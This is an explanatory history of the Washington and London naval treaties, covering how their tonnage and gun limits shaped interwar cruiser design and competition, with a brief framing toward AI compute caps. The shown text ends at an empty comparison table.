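# Treaty cruisers and naval competition under the Washington and London treaty limits, with lessons for AI compute caps

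## What the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 were agreements among the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy to limit their navies. The first capped the total strength of the largest warships, and the second set caps for most of the smaller ones. Both limited the weight of ships in tons and the calibre of guns (the diameter of the bore). Until almost all the treaties' provisions lapsed at the end of 1936, the navies kept competing, largely in ships and weapons that the treaties capped loosely or not at all. A cap on the computing power used to develop artificial intelligence could prompt the same response.

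In 1920 naval officers measured a fleet mainly by its battleships, which carried the heaviest guns and armour, and its battle cruisers, which carried similar guns but gave up armour for speed. Both types are capital ships under the treaties. Cruisers were smaller ships that navies used to scout and to protect or attack merchant shipping. Destroyers were smaller still and relied on torpedoes. Aircraft carriers were so new that the 1922 treaty classed every existing one as experimental.

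### The battleship race and Hughes's proposal

Countries kept building battleships after the First World War, even though the German fleet was gone. The United States was still completing its 1916 programme of ten battleships and six battle cruisers. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed more than 50 additional first-line ships, enough to overtake Britain, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history published by the US Navy. By late 1921 Japan had seven new capital ships launched, under construction or with material assembled, and had planned eight more. Britain had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were becoming obsolete, and it had begun spending money on four new ones.

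None of the three could easily afford this. The American economy had fallen into a deep recession after the war, and voters wanted lower military spending. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Tadashi Nakatani, 2021), an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, argues that a treaty looked like the only rational choice for any of them. Britain in particular risked finishing third in the race.

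Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan that named the ships to be scrapped. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that "one program inevitably leads to another" and that the powers had to end competition outright because nobody could regulate it while it continued. He proposed that nobody build capital ships for at least ten years. The United States would scrap 15 ships under construction, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 older ones. After the pause, the United States and Britain could each replace old ships up to a total of 500,000 tons, and Japan up to 300,000.

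Hughes also wanted to cap the smaller ships. His plan allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers. Japan's limits were 270,000, 54,000 and 48,000 tons, respectively. Hughes left out only aircraft, reasoning that a navy could readily adapt them from commercial types. Had the conference adopted these limits, they would have capped total tonnage from the start of the cruiser competition of the 1920s.

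### The bargain of 1922

The conference accepted the capital-ship plan with changes. The plan centred on a ratio of 5:5:3 between the American, British and Japanese battle fleets. This required Britain to give up its lead. The Japanese delegation estimated existing strengths at 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. In return, Britain got assured parity with the richer United States and remained free to build the cruisers it needed for the sea routes of its empire.

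The hardest dispute was over whether Japan would be allowed 60 or 70 per cent of American naval strength. The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent to win a war in the western Pacific, close to its own bases. According to 1914-1918-online, the US Navy's assessment was much the same, so the Americans insisted on 60. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 per cent over the protests of his own officers, citing relations with the United States and the state of Japan's finances.

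He obtained two things in exchange. One was the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap. Keeping it gave Japan two ships of the newest design, so the United States and Britain had to gain something to restore the ratio. According to *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report of December 1921, the United States would complete two ships already well advanced and scrap two old ones, and Britain, which had only one comparably modern ship, could build two new ones. These exchanges raised the final totals above those Hughes had proposed. Article IV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. Some later accounts, including Somogyi and Blanton, give the 500,000 and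 300,000 tons of the original plan.

Katō's other gain was Article XIX, a ban on new fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. The three powers also agreed not to enlarge existing repair facilities or strengthen coast defences there. The ban covered the Philippines and Guam for the United States, but not Hawaii. It covered Hong Kong and the islands east of 110° east for Britain, which left out Singapore, and Formosa and its outlying island groups for Japan. A fleet fights badly far from a dockyard, so the ban changed how much advantage the tonnage ratio gave each navy. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann's judgement that Japan's inferiority in tonnage kept it out of the eastern Pacific, while the ban made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult.

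According to Krepon, the United States ultimately gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, or nearly 1.8 million tons in all. These figures include unfinished ships, so they overstate the reduction in fleets at sea.

The 1922 treaty set no overall limits on submarines or cruisers. Britain tried to abolish submarines, which had nearly cut off its supplies during the war, but failed because of opposition, particularly from France. Britain also rejected the cruiser totals Hughes proposed. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, reports that the British believed they needed 70 cruisers to police the empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted, and that the delegates eventually dropped all limits on cruiser numbers and total tonnage. They agreed only on a maximum for each ship, which suited a class of cruisers Britain already had. When France ratified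 the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios for capital ships and carriers did not apply to other types, according to the French text in HMSO's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

### Total limits and per-ship limits

The treaties used two kinds of cap. Total limits, which historians call quantitative, restricted the combined tonnage or number of ships a navy could have in a class. Per-ship limits, which they call qualitative, restricted the size or gun calibre of each ship.

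A limit on total tonnage alone lets a navy choose between a few very large ships and many small ones, while a limit on the size of each ship alone lets it build as many as it can pay for. Together, the two limits nearly fix the makeup of a fleet. With a maximum of 35,000 tons per ship, a total of 525,000 tons allows 15 ships of the largest size, and Japan's total of 315,000 allows nine. A navy could build smaller capital ships in larger numbers, but it could not add a ship without giving up tonnage elsewhere in the class.

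The 1922 treaty limited both the total tonnage of capital ships and carriers and the size and guns of each ship, but for cruisers it limited only the individual ship. Article XI held every other warship to 10,000 tons, and Article XII held its guns to 8 inches. Any new warship above either figure, unless it was a carrier, counted as a capital ship and used up part of a navy's capital ship tonnage. Within these limits, a navy could build as many cruisers as it could afford.

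The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also divided cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches in calibre, later known as heavy cruisers, and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less, later known as light cruisers.

| Type of ship | 1922: total limit | 1922: per-ship limit | 1930: total limit | 1930: per-ship limit |
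|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | US and British Empire 525,000 tons each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each. Ten-year building holiday, with exceptions | 35,000 tons; 16-inch guns | 1922 totals kept. No new keels 1931–1936, except French and Italian ships due earlier. US gives up 3 ships, Britain 5, Japan 1 | Unchanged |
| Aircraft carriers | US and British Empire 135,000 tons each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships; 8-inch guns | 1922 totals kept, but carriers of 10,000 tons or less now count | As in 1922; guns of at most 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less |
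| Heavy cruisers | None | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns | US 180,000 tons (18 ships); Britain 146,800 (15); Japan 108,400 (12) | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns |
| Light cruisers | None | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns | US 143,500 tons; Britain 192,200; Japan 100,450 | 10,000 tons; 6.1-inch guns |
| Destroyers | None | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns | US and Britain 150,000 tons each; Japan 105,500 | 1,850 tons; 5.1-inch guns; at most 16% of tonnage in ships above 1,500 tons |
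| Submarines | None | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns | US, Britain and Japan 52,700 tons each | 2,000 tons; 5.1-inch guns; three larger boats allowed to each navy |
| Surface warships of 600 tons or less | None | 10,000 tons; 8-inch guns | None | No additional limit |
| Aircraft | None | None | None | None |

Part III of the 1930 treaty, which set the new tonnage totals, bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy accepted no total limits on cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, therefore let the three bound powers exceed their limits in some cases. If construction by a country not bound by Part III threatened one of them, it could raise its own tonnage after notifying the other two, which could then make proportionate increases.

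Japan's total tonnage allowance across the four categories was just under 70 per cent of the American one, compared with the 60 per cent of 1922. Its share was 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and 100 per cent in submarines. Britain and the United States settled their own dispute by allowing the Americans more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones.

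For capital ships, the London treaty mostly sped up reductions already planned at Washington. Its extra scrapping cut the British, American and Japanese battle fleets to 15, 15 and 9 ships, levels that the replacement tables in HMSO had scheduled for 1936. Each navy could keep one of the discarded ships for training, with much of its armour, armament and boiler power removed.

### Standard displacement

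A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. That weight changes with the coal, oil and food on board, and before 1922 each navy had its own system of measurement. To set a common limit, the 1922 treaty defined standard displacement as that of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board".

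"Complete" covers the hull, armour and fittings, "engined" the machinery, and "fully manned" the crew. The definition also includes armament and ammunition, equipment and outfit (the ship's working gear), provisions and fresh water for the crew, and miscellaneous stores and implements of every description. All of these count in the quantities intended for war, so a navy could not lower a ship's rating by leaving shells ashore in peacetime.

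The treaty figure for a ship's displacement excluded only fuel, the larger item, and reserve feed water, the spare water that a steamship carries for its boilers. A warship leaving port was therefore heavier than its treaty figure, sometimes by a wide margin, without breaking any rule. The exclusion also affected design, because another thousand tons of armour counted in full against the allowance, while another thousand tons of oil used up only the weight of the larger tanks and the structure around them.

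The treaties measured displacement in British long tons of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms, so a 10,000-ton cruiser displaced 10,160 metric tons. Ships already complete in 1922 kept their existing national tonnage ratings. The 1930 treaty defined submarine tonnage separately, as surface displacement excluding fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water, ballast water and the water in the non-watertight parts of the hull.

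The 1922 treaty required each party to tell the others the standard displacement and main dimensions of each of its new capital ships and carriers. The 1930 treaty extended this requirement to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with reports due within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion.

### Chronology

- 6 February 1922: the five powers signed the Washington treaty. It came into force on 17 August 1923.
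- 1927: the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to settle limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused to take part, and the conference failed because the three could not agree on how to divide the tonnage.
- 22 April 1930: the five powers signed the London treaty, with the new total limits for three of them.
- 25 March 1936: the United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty, to run until the end of 1942. In the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* the total limits are gone. What remains is a set of per-ship limits, including 8,000 tons for new light cruisers, a halt to new heavy cruisers until 1943, and a duty to announce building programmes in advance.
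- 31 December 1936: the Washington treaty expired, Japan having given the required two years' notice in December 1934. The 1930 treaty expired on the same day, apart from its rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, which had no time limit.

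## Why the 10,000-ton maximum became the normal size

Most cruisers of the First World War displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns, according to *Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), a history of the interwar naval talks. Within five years of the 1922 treaty, all five powers were building to its maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the new ships became known as treaty cruisers.

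### Where the figures came from

The limit suited Britain's Hawkins-class cruisers, which were designed during the war for long searches for German warships that attacked merchant shipping. They displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, just within the limits agreed at Washington. These nearly new ships would have exceeded a ceiling of 8,000 tons or 7 inches. Britain meant to keep the four ships for a long time, and according to Hansard (1930), the record of debates in the British Parliament, they would not be due for replacement until 1934 to 1936.

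The Hawkins class also impressed American officers who served in London during the war. The US Navy's planning section suggested a similar ship, and in 1920 Rear Admiral Thomas Badger proposed ten "scout cruisers" of 10,000 tons to the General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised on ship design. The board recommended much the same programme in 1921. Its engineers had also drawn up designs for ships of 8,250 and 12,000 tons. Many officers thought America's newest cruisers, the Omaha class of only 7,050 tons, lacked the range for the Pacific. The board eventually asked for a range of 10,000 miles, a speed of 35 knots and heavier guns than those of the Hawkins class.

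The board chose the 8-inch gun even though its own studies expected a 6-inch gun to score more hits. A sailor could load a 100-pound 6-inch shell by hand, while a 250-pound 8-inch shell needed machinery, which slowed the rate of fire. The larger gun fired a greater weight of metal and was slightly more accurate beyond 8,000 yards. Fanning suspects that the board preferred it simply because it was larger.

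The limit suited both the American and British navies, but accounts differ on who proposed the treaty figures. Fanning says Hughes put them forward in December 1921 on the General Board's advice. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* credits the British, who wanted to keep existing ships.

The evidence that Japan was heading for the same size is weaker. Papers Past's *Naval Power*, a newspaper report of May 1924, lists three cruisers of 3,100 to 5,570 tons that Japan began in 1922, then four of 7,500 tons, and only then ships of 10,000. According to Hansard, William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy, later told Parliament that Japan was building four cruisers of 7,100 tons and four of 10,000, and that he knew of no plans for more of the smaller type. Japan had been building larger cruisers in steps, and it went to the maximum after the treaty set one.

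### A model of building to the cap

Suppose a navy has a fixed budget B for cruisers. A cruiser of s tons costs c(s) and has a fighting value v(s). The navy can afford B/c(s) ships, and their combined fighting value is

B × v(s)/c(s).

The best ship is the one with the highest v(s)/c(s), or fighting value per unit of money, whatever the navy's budget. If each increase in size up to the cap raises value by a larger percentage than cost, rich and poor navies should both build at the cap, though the poor navy will build fewer ships.

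In the same answer, Bridgeman said that a 7,100-ton Japanese cruiser cost 16 to 17 million yen and a 10,000-ton one about 22 million. The larger ship had 41 per cent more tonnage but cost only about a third more, so it was the better purchase if it was worth more than about 1.33 of the smaller ones.

Nobody could measure a cruiser's worth exactly, because it depended on which ships the cruiser might meet. A 7,100-ton cruiser could beat most of the cruisers afloat in 1922, but against a 10,000-ton ship with more guns and similar speed, it would probably lose and might not be able to escape. Each navy that built to the limit therefore reduced the value of every smaller cruiser in the other navies. The General Board reasoned this way about Britain and wanted American cruisers to outgun British ones so that the American ships could patrol freely.

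The cap also made the largest permitted ship unusually safe to buy. Without a treaty, a navy that built a 10,000-ton cruiser had to worry that a rival would reply with one of 12,000 tons. The treaty's building holiday for capital ships covered the larger ship, so no navy could build anything between a treaty cruiser and a battleship. Existing capital ships were almost the only threat to a treaty cruiser, and of these only battle cruisers were fast enough to hunt it. A 1931 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, counted seven battle cruisers in the world and ten times as many treaty cruisers.

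The model leaves out the fact that a ship cannot patrol two sea routes at once. It adds up fighting value as though one strong ship could always replace two weak ones. A navy with many routes to guard needs a certain number of ships, each strong enough to deal with a likely attacker. Once a ship meets that standard, extra size adds little, so the navy does best with the smallest adequate cruiser. But the standard depends on what other navies build. If the likely attacker displaces 10,000 tons, a 6,000-ton escort may not be adequate.

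A total limit changes the calculation because tons replace money as the scarce resource. With a total of T tons, the navy can build T/s ships, and their combined value is T × v(s)/s. Large ships lose the advantage of being cheaper per ton. With the Japanese figures, the choice looks like this:

| What is fixed | Ships of 10,000 tons | Ships of 7,100 tons | Value at which the larger ship is the better choice |
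|---|---|---|---|
| A budget of 220 million yen | 10 | 13 | More than 1.33 smaller ships |
| A total limit of 100,000 tons | 10 | 14 | More than 1.41 smaller ships |

A navy that valued one larger ship as much as 1.37 smaller ones would build large ships under the budget but small ones under the total tonnage limit. The difference is modest in this example. More importantly, under a total limit a navy can no longer get both larger ships and more of them by spending more.

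### What the five powers built

In the 1920s, navies planned cruisers in response to one another's programmes. Fanning dates the start of Japan's first four 10,000-ton cruisers to 1923, although the newspaper report puts the first one in January 1924. The British naval staff recommended building seventeen cruisers of that size in 1923, and the General Board then asked for sixteen.

Governments approved fewer cruisers than their navies wanted. Britain's Labour government of 1924 cut a planned batch of eight to five. The US Congress authorised eight that year but had funded only two by March 1925, and the first, the *Pensacola*, was laid down on 27 October 1926, according to SilverHawkAuthor, a military history website. The French navy asked for twenty-one treaty cruisers and got seven because France lacked the money and shipyard capacity for more, according to the history site Weapons and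 Warfare.

Ministers' answers in Hansard (1925, 1928 and 1930) give counts at different dates, and Time magazine published another shortly before the Geneva conference of 1927. These counts do not all measure the same thing, so the rows below cannot be added together.

| Date and what was counted | British Empire | United States | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1925: cruisers of all sizes laid down since November 1918 | 5 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
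| 1927: cruisers of the new 8-inch type, including unfinished ships | 14 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| November 1928: 10,000-ton cruisers | 7 complete, 6 building | None complete, 8 building | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| July 1930: cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less laid down since 1918 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 4 | 4 |

Japan built the most cruisers in the first years after the war, but many of them were small. Britain then took the lead in treaty cruisers. The United States, whose officers had planned a 10,000-ton ship in 1920, started last.

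The British zero in the last row is the most striking figure. Britain wanted many small cruisers more than any other power did, yet it laid down no cruisers with 6-inch guns for more than a decade. It economised on two of its 8-inch ships, the *York* and the *Exeter*, which displaced well under 10,000 tons. But it would not go back to the smaller gun while other navies were building 8-inch cruisers.

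A 1925 newspaper article in Papers Past already reported that experts in all the leading powers were aiming for the greatest speed and striking power the class allowed, and it predicted a new naval race. Time priced each ship at about $10 million and blamed the failure to limit how many could be built.

### The quarrel at Geneva

President Coolidge called the Geneva conference of 1927 to set the total limits that the Washington treaty lacked. It opened on 20 June and collapsed on 4 August, mainly because the British and Americans could not agree about cruisers.

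Britain wanted seventy cruisers, a figure that came from Admiral John Jellicoe, who had toured the empire in 1919 and 1920. It could not afford that many at 10,000 tons each, so it wanted every navy's cruisers to be smaller. As Szudarek (2014) explains in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, Britain planned to divide cruisers into heavy and light and limit only the number of heavy ones. It could then have built as many small cruisers as it could pay for, with fewer large ones to threaten them.

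The Americans wanted cruisers with long range because the western Pacific lay about 5,000 miles from their west coast and 3,000 from Pearl Harbor, and the Washington treaty banned new bases there. A ship that cannot refuel on the way needs large tanks, and so a large hull. The *Proceedings* article estimated that Britain, with bases along the main trade routes, could make good use of 6,500-ton cruisers, while the United States needed 9,000 tons or more. The treaty thus strengthened the American case for large cruisers both by permitting them and by ruling out new bases that would have made smaller ones practical.

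According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), the American plan gave Britain and the United States 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each, and Japan 150,000 to 180,000. The British sought seventy to seventy-five cruisers. Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval delegate, calculated that these would total 600,000 tons. The Americans later raised their offer to 400,000 tons, the most the General Board would accept.

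The model shows why compromise was so hard. With 300,000 tons, the United States could have thirty ships of the largest size, while seventy British ships would average less than 4,300 tons each. At 400,000 tons, the British average rises to about 5,700. Seventy ships of 6,500 tons would have needed 455,000 tons, not far from the final American offer, so tonnage alone did not make agreement impossible. But Britain would have had to accept an average of under 6,000 tons while the United States used much of an equal allowance for 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, of which Jones expected to build twenty-five.

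The Americans refused to divide the class because the General Board feared a split would force them to build smaller ships with shorter range. They also suspected Britain's motives. Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers. A converted liner with 6-inch guns could trouble a light cruiser but had little chance against an 8-inch one. The *Proceedings* article suggested this was why the British disliked treaty cruisers in other navies so much.

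Most ministers in London came to think that letting the conference fail was less bad than accepting the American demands. Before it met, Ronald Campbell, a Foreign Office official, had warned that in Washington, "if no agreement is reached, the case for building is unassailable." He was right, and by February 1929 the United States had thirty-three cruisers built, building or authorised, twenty-three of them with 8-inch guns.

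Jones later cast doubt on how much those 8-inch guns mattered. In 1929, when the two governments were looking for a way to compare cruisers, he rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one because its faster fire delivered the same weight of shell. If he was right, the Americans needed a large cruiser mostly for its range, and a large hull with 6-inch guns would have served them nearly as well. The 1930 settlement, which capped heavy and light cruisers separately, allowed such ships.

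### Did the treaty create the treaty cruiser?

The *Proceedings* article argued that the Washington conference produced the 10,000-ton cruiser, and that nothing in the war had justified such a ship, at least for the European navies. In its account, the war had discredited the old armoured cruiser, which was too slow to catch light cruisers and too weak to fight battle cruisers. Navies were turning to fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns and to very large battle cruisers when the conference all but ended battle cruiser construction.

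The American plans of 1920 are strong evidence that the 10,000-ton design did not originate with the treaty. The US Navy wanted a ship of that size before anyone had called the Washington conference, and Britain's Hawkins class already existed. An unsourced post in the online discussion *AHC/WI* reports that the French Admiral Grasset also argued for 10,000-ton cruisers, with 7- or 8-inch guns, because the Versailles treaty allowed Germany ships of up to that size. The British officer Frederic Dreyer reportedly feared that cruisers would keep getting larger, leaving Britain with too few ships, and regretted that the Hawkins class had started the trend.

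Planning a 10,000-ton cruiser did not mean building a fleet of them, however. The United States commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923, and Congress authorised the new type only after Japan and Britain had programmes of their own. Japan was still building cruisers of about 7,100 tons. *Smaller Cruisers*, a 1936 report in Papers Past, said the British Admiralty had always considered 10,000 tons excessive. It put the saving from an 8,000-ton limit at £300,000 a ship. Without the treaty, the United States would probably have built some 10,000-ton cruisers eventually, but five navies would have been much less likely to settle on the same size within a few years.

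Without the treaties, cruisers might also have grown past 10,000 tons. Before the First World War, armoured cruisers had reached about 15,000 tons as navies tried to outbuild one another. Scott Kenny, who started an online debate on this question, guessed that cruisers would have reached 15,000 to 17,000 tons. Another contributor replied that Britain was seriously considering 10-inch guns in 1921, but that the Americans had rejected even 12,000 tons as too expensive for the number of ships they needed. Neither contributor cites documents. The later American Baltimore class, which displaced about 13,000 tons, shows that designers could use the extra weight, but the United States built it with a wartime budget.

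On this evidence, the limit probably kept the largest cruisers smaller than they would eventually have become, but it also made ordinary cruisers larger in the 1920s. The second effect was more visible, and more expensive for a navy that needed many cruisers.

The *Proceedings* article was harshest on whether the money bought useful ships. It used the British strategist Julian Corbett's 1911 distinction between the battle fleet, which wins control of the sea, and cruisers, which use that control to protect their own side's shipping and stop the enemy's. Cruisers therefore have to be numerous, and each can be fairly weak. By this standard, the article argued, the treaty cruiser was not a cruiser. Apart from its longer range, it was no better than a ship with 6-inch guns at stopping merchant vessels. It gave no wider view when scouting, and its slower-firing guns made it worse at breaking up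 torpedo attacks on the fleet. It was too slow to run down a 33-knot light cruiser and too weak to survive against battleships.

The remaining job was to destroy other cruisers on the trade routes. According to the article, navies had built the type partly "because others have them". It predicted that the costs would spread, since destroyers, carriers and eventually battleships would have to change to cope with it. It conceded that the ships were a serious danger to aircraft carriers, and that they were mainly defensive because they used up tonnage that could have gone into commerce raiders. It also endorsed Britain's use of six of its own to protect trade overseas, with at least two more due to join them.

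## How designers got more fighting power from 10,000 tons

All five navies were building to the same maximum, so none could get a stronger cruiser by making it larger. Designers had to fit more speed, guns and armour into 10,000 tons, and most additions meant taking weight from something else. The first treaty cruisers were fast and heavily armed but thinly protected. By 1934 France and the United States had completed ships of about the same tonnage with more than four inches of armour on their sides.

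### A cruiser as a weight budget

Naval architects sort a warship's weight into a few groups. The hull is the structure of the ship. The machinery includes the boilers, turbines, gearing, shafts and propellers. The armour is mainly a belt of vertical plates along the waterline, a thick deck, and plates around the magazines and turrets. The armament is the guns, their turrets and ammunition, and any torpedo tubes. Everything else, from boats to food, counts as equipment and stores. The 1922 treaty therefore required that

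hull + machinery + armour + armament + equipment and stores ≤ 10,000 tons.

Two French cruisers show how differently designers could divide their 10,000 tons. The *Duquesne*, completed in 1927, had only 430 tons of armour, according to *Duquesne heavy cruisers (1928)* on Navypedia, an online warship reference, while the *Algérie*, completed in 1934, had 2,657 tons, also according to Navypedia. The weight of the engines has to be estimated. A table in *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, a British engineering paper from the treaty years, implies about 46 pounds per horsepower for a cruiser, or about 20.5 tons per 1,000 horsepower.

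| | *Duquesne* | *Algérie* |
|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | 120,000 | 84,000 |
| Machinery (estimate) | 2,460 tons | 1,720 tons |
| Armour | 430 tons | 2,660 tons |
| Hull, armament, equipment and stores (remainder) | 7,110 tons | 5,730 tons |
| Standard displacement | 10,000 tons | 10,110 tons |

Both ships carried eight 8-inch guns, but the *Algérie* had about 2,230 tons more armour. Its less powerful engines freed roughly 740 tons of that. Most of the rest came from the last group, partly because the *Algérie* was five metres shorter. Some of the difference may only reflect how the weights were classified, because the *Algérie* had thick internal bulkheads against torpedoes, and such steel can be counted as either hull or protection.

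### What a knot, a turret or an inch of armour cost

Speed required a lot of weight because the power a ship needs rises much faster than its speed. The *Duquesne* and its sister ship easily made 30 knots on half power. The last 3.7 knots therefore took the other 60,000 horsepower, which required about 1,230 tons of machinery. Each of those knots added roughly 330 tons, three-quarters of the weight of all the armour on the ship.

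British designers faced the same choice with the Kent class, their first treaty cruisers. In *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions*, a US Navy study, Sims, Bosworth and colleagues (2005) report that the Admiralty wanted 33 knots and that its chief designer intended to leave out the belt. They settled on 31.5 knots and a one-inch belt. By the usual rule of thumb that power rises with the cube of speed, reaching 33 knots would have taken 12,000 more horsepower and about 250 more tons of machinery. At the steeper rate of the *Duquesne*, it would have taken about twice that.

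The weight of belt armour is easier to estimate. The Japanese cruiser *Furutaka* had a belt 80 metres long and 4.1 metres high, according to Navypedia's *Furutaka heavy cruisers (1926)*. Steel weighs about 7.85 metric tons per cubic metre, so each inch of belt thickness added about 130 tons, counting both sides of the ship. This belt protected only the machinery. A belt 50 percent longer, covering the magazines too, would have weighed nearly 200 tons per inch of thickness.

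A pair of 8-inch guns with their mounting and light armour weighed roughly 200 tons. A hundred 250-pound shells for each gun added 22 tons, not counting propellant. The turret also needed a magazine, an armoured tube leading down to it, and a longer hull to hold them all. By these rough estimates, a navy could have one more knot of speed, one more turret with its fittings, or about two more inches of belt armour for the same weight.

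In November 1923, US Navy designers drew a 620-foot cruiser with twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots. Its only armour was light plating on the conning tower, the post from which officers steered in battle. Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"*, a page on the surviving drawing, says the design was still too heavy and too costly. About fourteen months later, their bureau drew a 600-foot ship with nine guns and a speed of 32.8 knots to show the General Board what it would take to limit size and cost, according to Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 8*.

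Navies could use these trade-offs to judge boasts about foreign ships. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* warned that if two 10,000-ton cruisers had equal speed and protection but one carried more guns, its designers had probably sacrificed something less visible. They might have accepted engines that wore out sooner or guns that loaded more slowly.

### Ways of saving weight

Lightening the engines often saved little weight. Boilers made up more than a quarter of a cruiser's machinery weight, and designers could make them smaller and lighter by burning oil faster. Destroyers did this, burning 1.3 to 1.4 pounds of oil an hour per square foot of heating surface, compared with 1.0 in cruisers. This saved one pound per horsepower, which would have been about 36 tons in a Kent-class cruiser, but the boilers wasted more fuel, wore out sooner and failed more often.

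Designers saved weight by using fewer, larger boilers, because one big boiler weighs less than two small ones with the same total output. The *Furutaka* had twelve boilers for 102,000 horsepower, or 8,500 each, while the *Algérie* had six for 84,000, or 14,000 each. The length of the flame from an oil sprayer limited how large a boiler could be. Faster-turning propellers also allowed lighter gearing and shafts, but they drove the ship less efficiently and could shake the hull.

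A second method was to make the armour part of the ship's structure. Ordinary armour plate had a hardened outer face, and shipbuilders bolted it to the hull over a layer of teak, so it added almost nothing to the ship's strength. In the *Arethusa*, completed in 1914, Britain instead riveted a tough high-tensile steel into the side. In thicknesses below four inches, this steel stopped shells nearly as well as the hardened plate. Sims and colleagues think most of the weight saving came from leaving out the bolts and backing. A hull bends like a long box, with the deck and bottom taking most of the strain, so a belt halfway up the side adds only a little strength.

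The Japanese designer Captain Yuzuru Hiraga took the idea further. Japan tested it on the *Yubari*, an experimental cruiser of about 3,300 tons. In the *Furutaka*, Hiraga made both the belt and the armoured deck carry part of the load on the hull. He also gave the ship a wavy upper deck, high at the bow and as low as possible at the stern, so that it had no more side plating than it needed.

Shipbuilders also saved weight by welding hull plates instead of riveting them. A weld joins plates edge to edge, while a riveted joint needs overlapping plates or a strip behind the seam. Light alloys could replace steel in parts that carried little stress, such as deckhouses. Both methods were risky when new, and in Japan's later *Mogami* class, welded seams opened when the guns fired. American designers of the early 1930s estimated that running the frames lengthwise and using more high-grade steel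 would free 280 tons for protection in a new light cruiser, enough to thicken a belt the size of the *Furutaka*'s by about two inches.

Putting the guns in fewer, larger turrets saved weight. The *Pensacola*, the first American treaty cruiser, carried ten 8-inch guns in four turrets, two with three guns and two with two. The *Northampton* class that followed carried nine guns in three triple turrets. By giving up one gun, the designers saved a turret, the armour around it and the space below it. They used some of what they saved to raise the sides of the hull, which made the ships better in rough seas.

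### The effect of leaving out fuel

At the Washington conference, the United States objected to any measure of displacement that included fuel. American ships needed enough fuel to cross the Pacific, while an Italian cruiser might never leave the Mediterranean. Naval Gazing explains that if fuel counted, the Americans would have to give up guns and armour to carry it.

The 10,000-ton limit excluded fuel, which helped long-range ships such as the Kent class. These ships carried 3,200 to 3,400 tons of oil, according to Navypedia, and could travel 13,300 nautical miles at 12 knots. Fully loaded, they displaced more than 13,400 tons. The *Duquesne* carried 1,820 tons of oil and could travel 5,500 miles at 13 knots. If the limit had included a full load of fuel, a Kent would have had about 6,700 tons left for everything else, about 1,500 tons less than the *Duquesne*.

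The treaty limit excluded fuel, so every navy could also give its ships more range while adding little to their treaty tonnage. The *Algérie* carried 3,186 tons of oil, 75 per cent more than the *Duquesne*, but only the extra weight of its larger tanks counted toward the limit. The main drawback was that a fully laden ship was slower.

The exclusion of fuel also rewarded inefficient engines. Feed-water heaters and larger turbines save fuel but add weight. Suppose such equipment weighs 50 tons and saves 300 tons of oil on a long voyage. The loaded ship is 250 tons lighter, but its treaty displacement is 50 tons higher. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships* noted that this made it especially hard to balance full-power efficiency against weight. Efficiency at cruising speed was less of a problem because a small extra turbine was enough.

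Some designers also tried to use weight that did not count toward the limit. A turret needs a counterweight behind its guns, and Sims and colleagues say that American concept designs used drinking water for this because the designers thought it might be exempt. The treaty's definition does include drinking water. A reader's comment on the blog Naval Gazing describes a version that used reserve boiler water, which was exempt, but the blog's author did not know which navy had done this.

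### The designs compared

The table gives standard displacement as declared or designed, except where it notes a different result.

| Ship or class | Completed | Tons | Main guns | Thickest belt | Speed in knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
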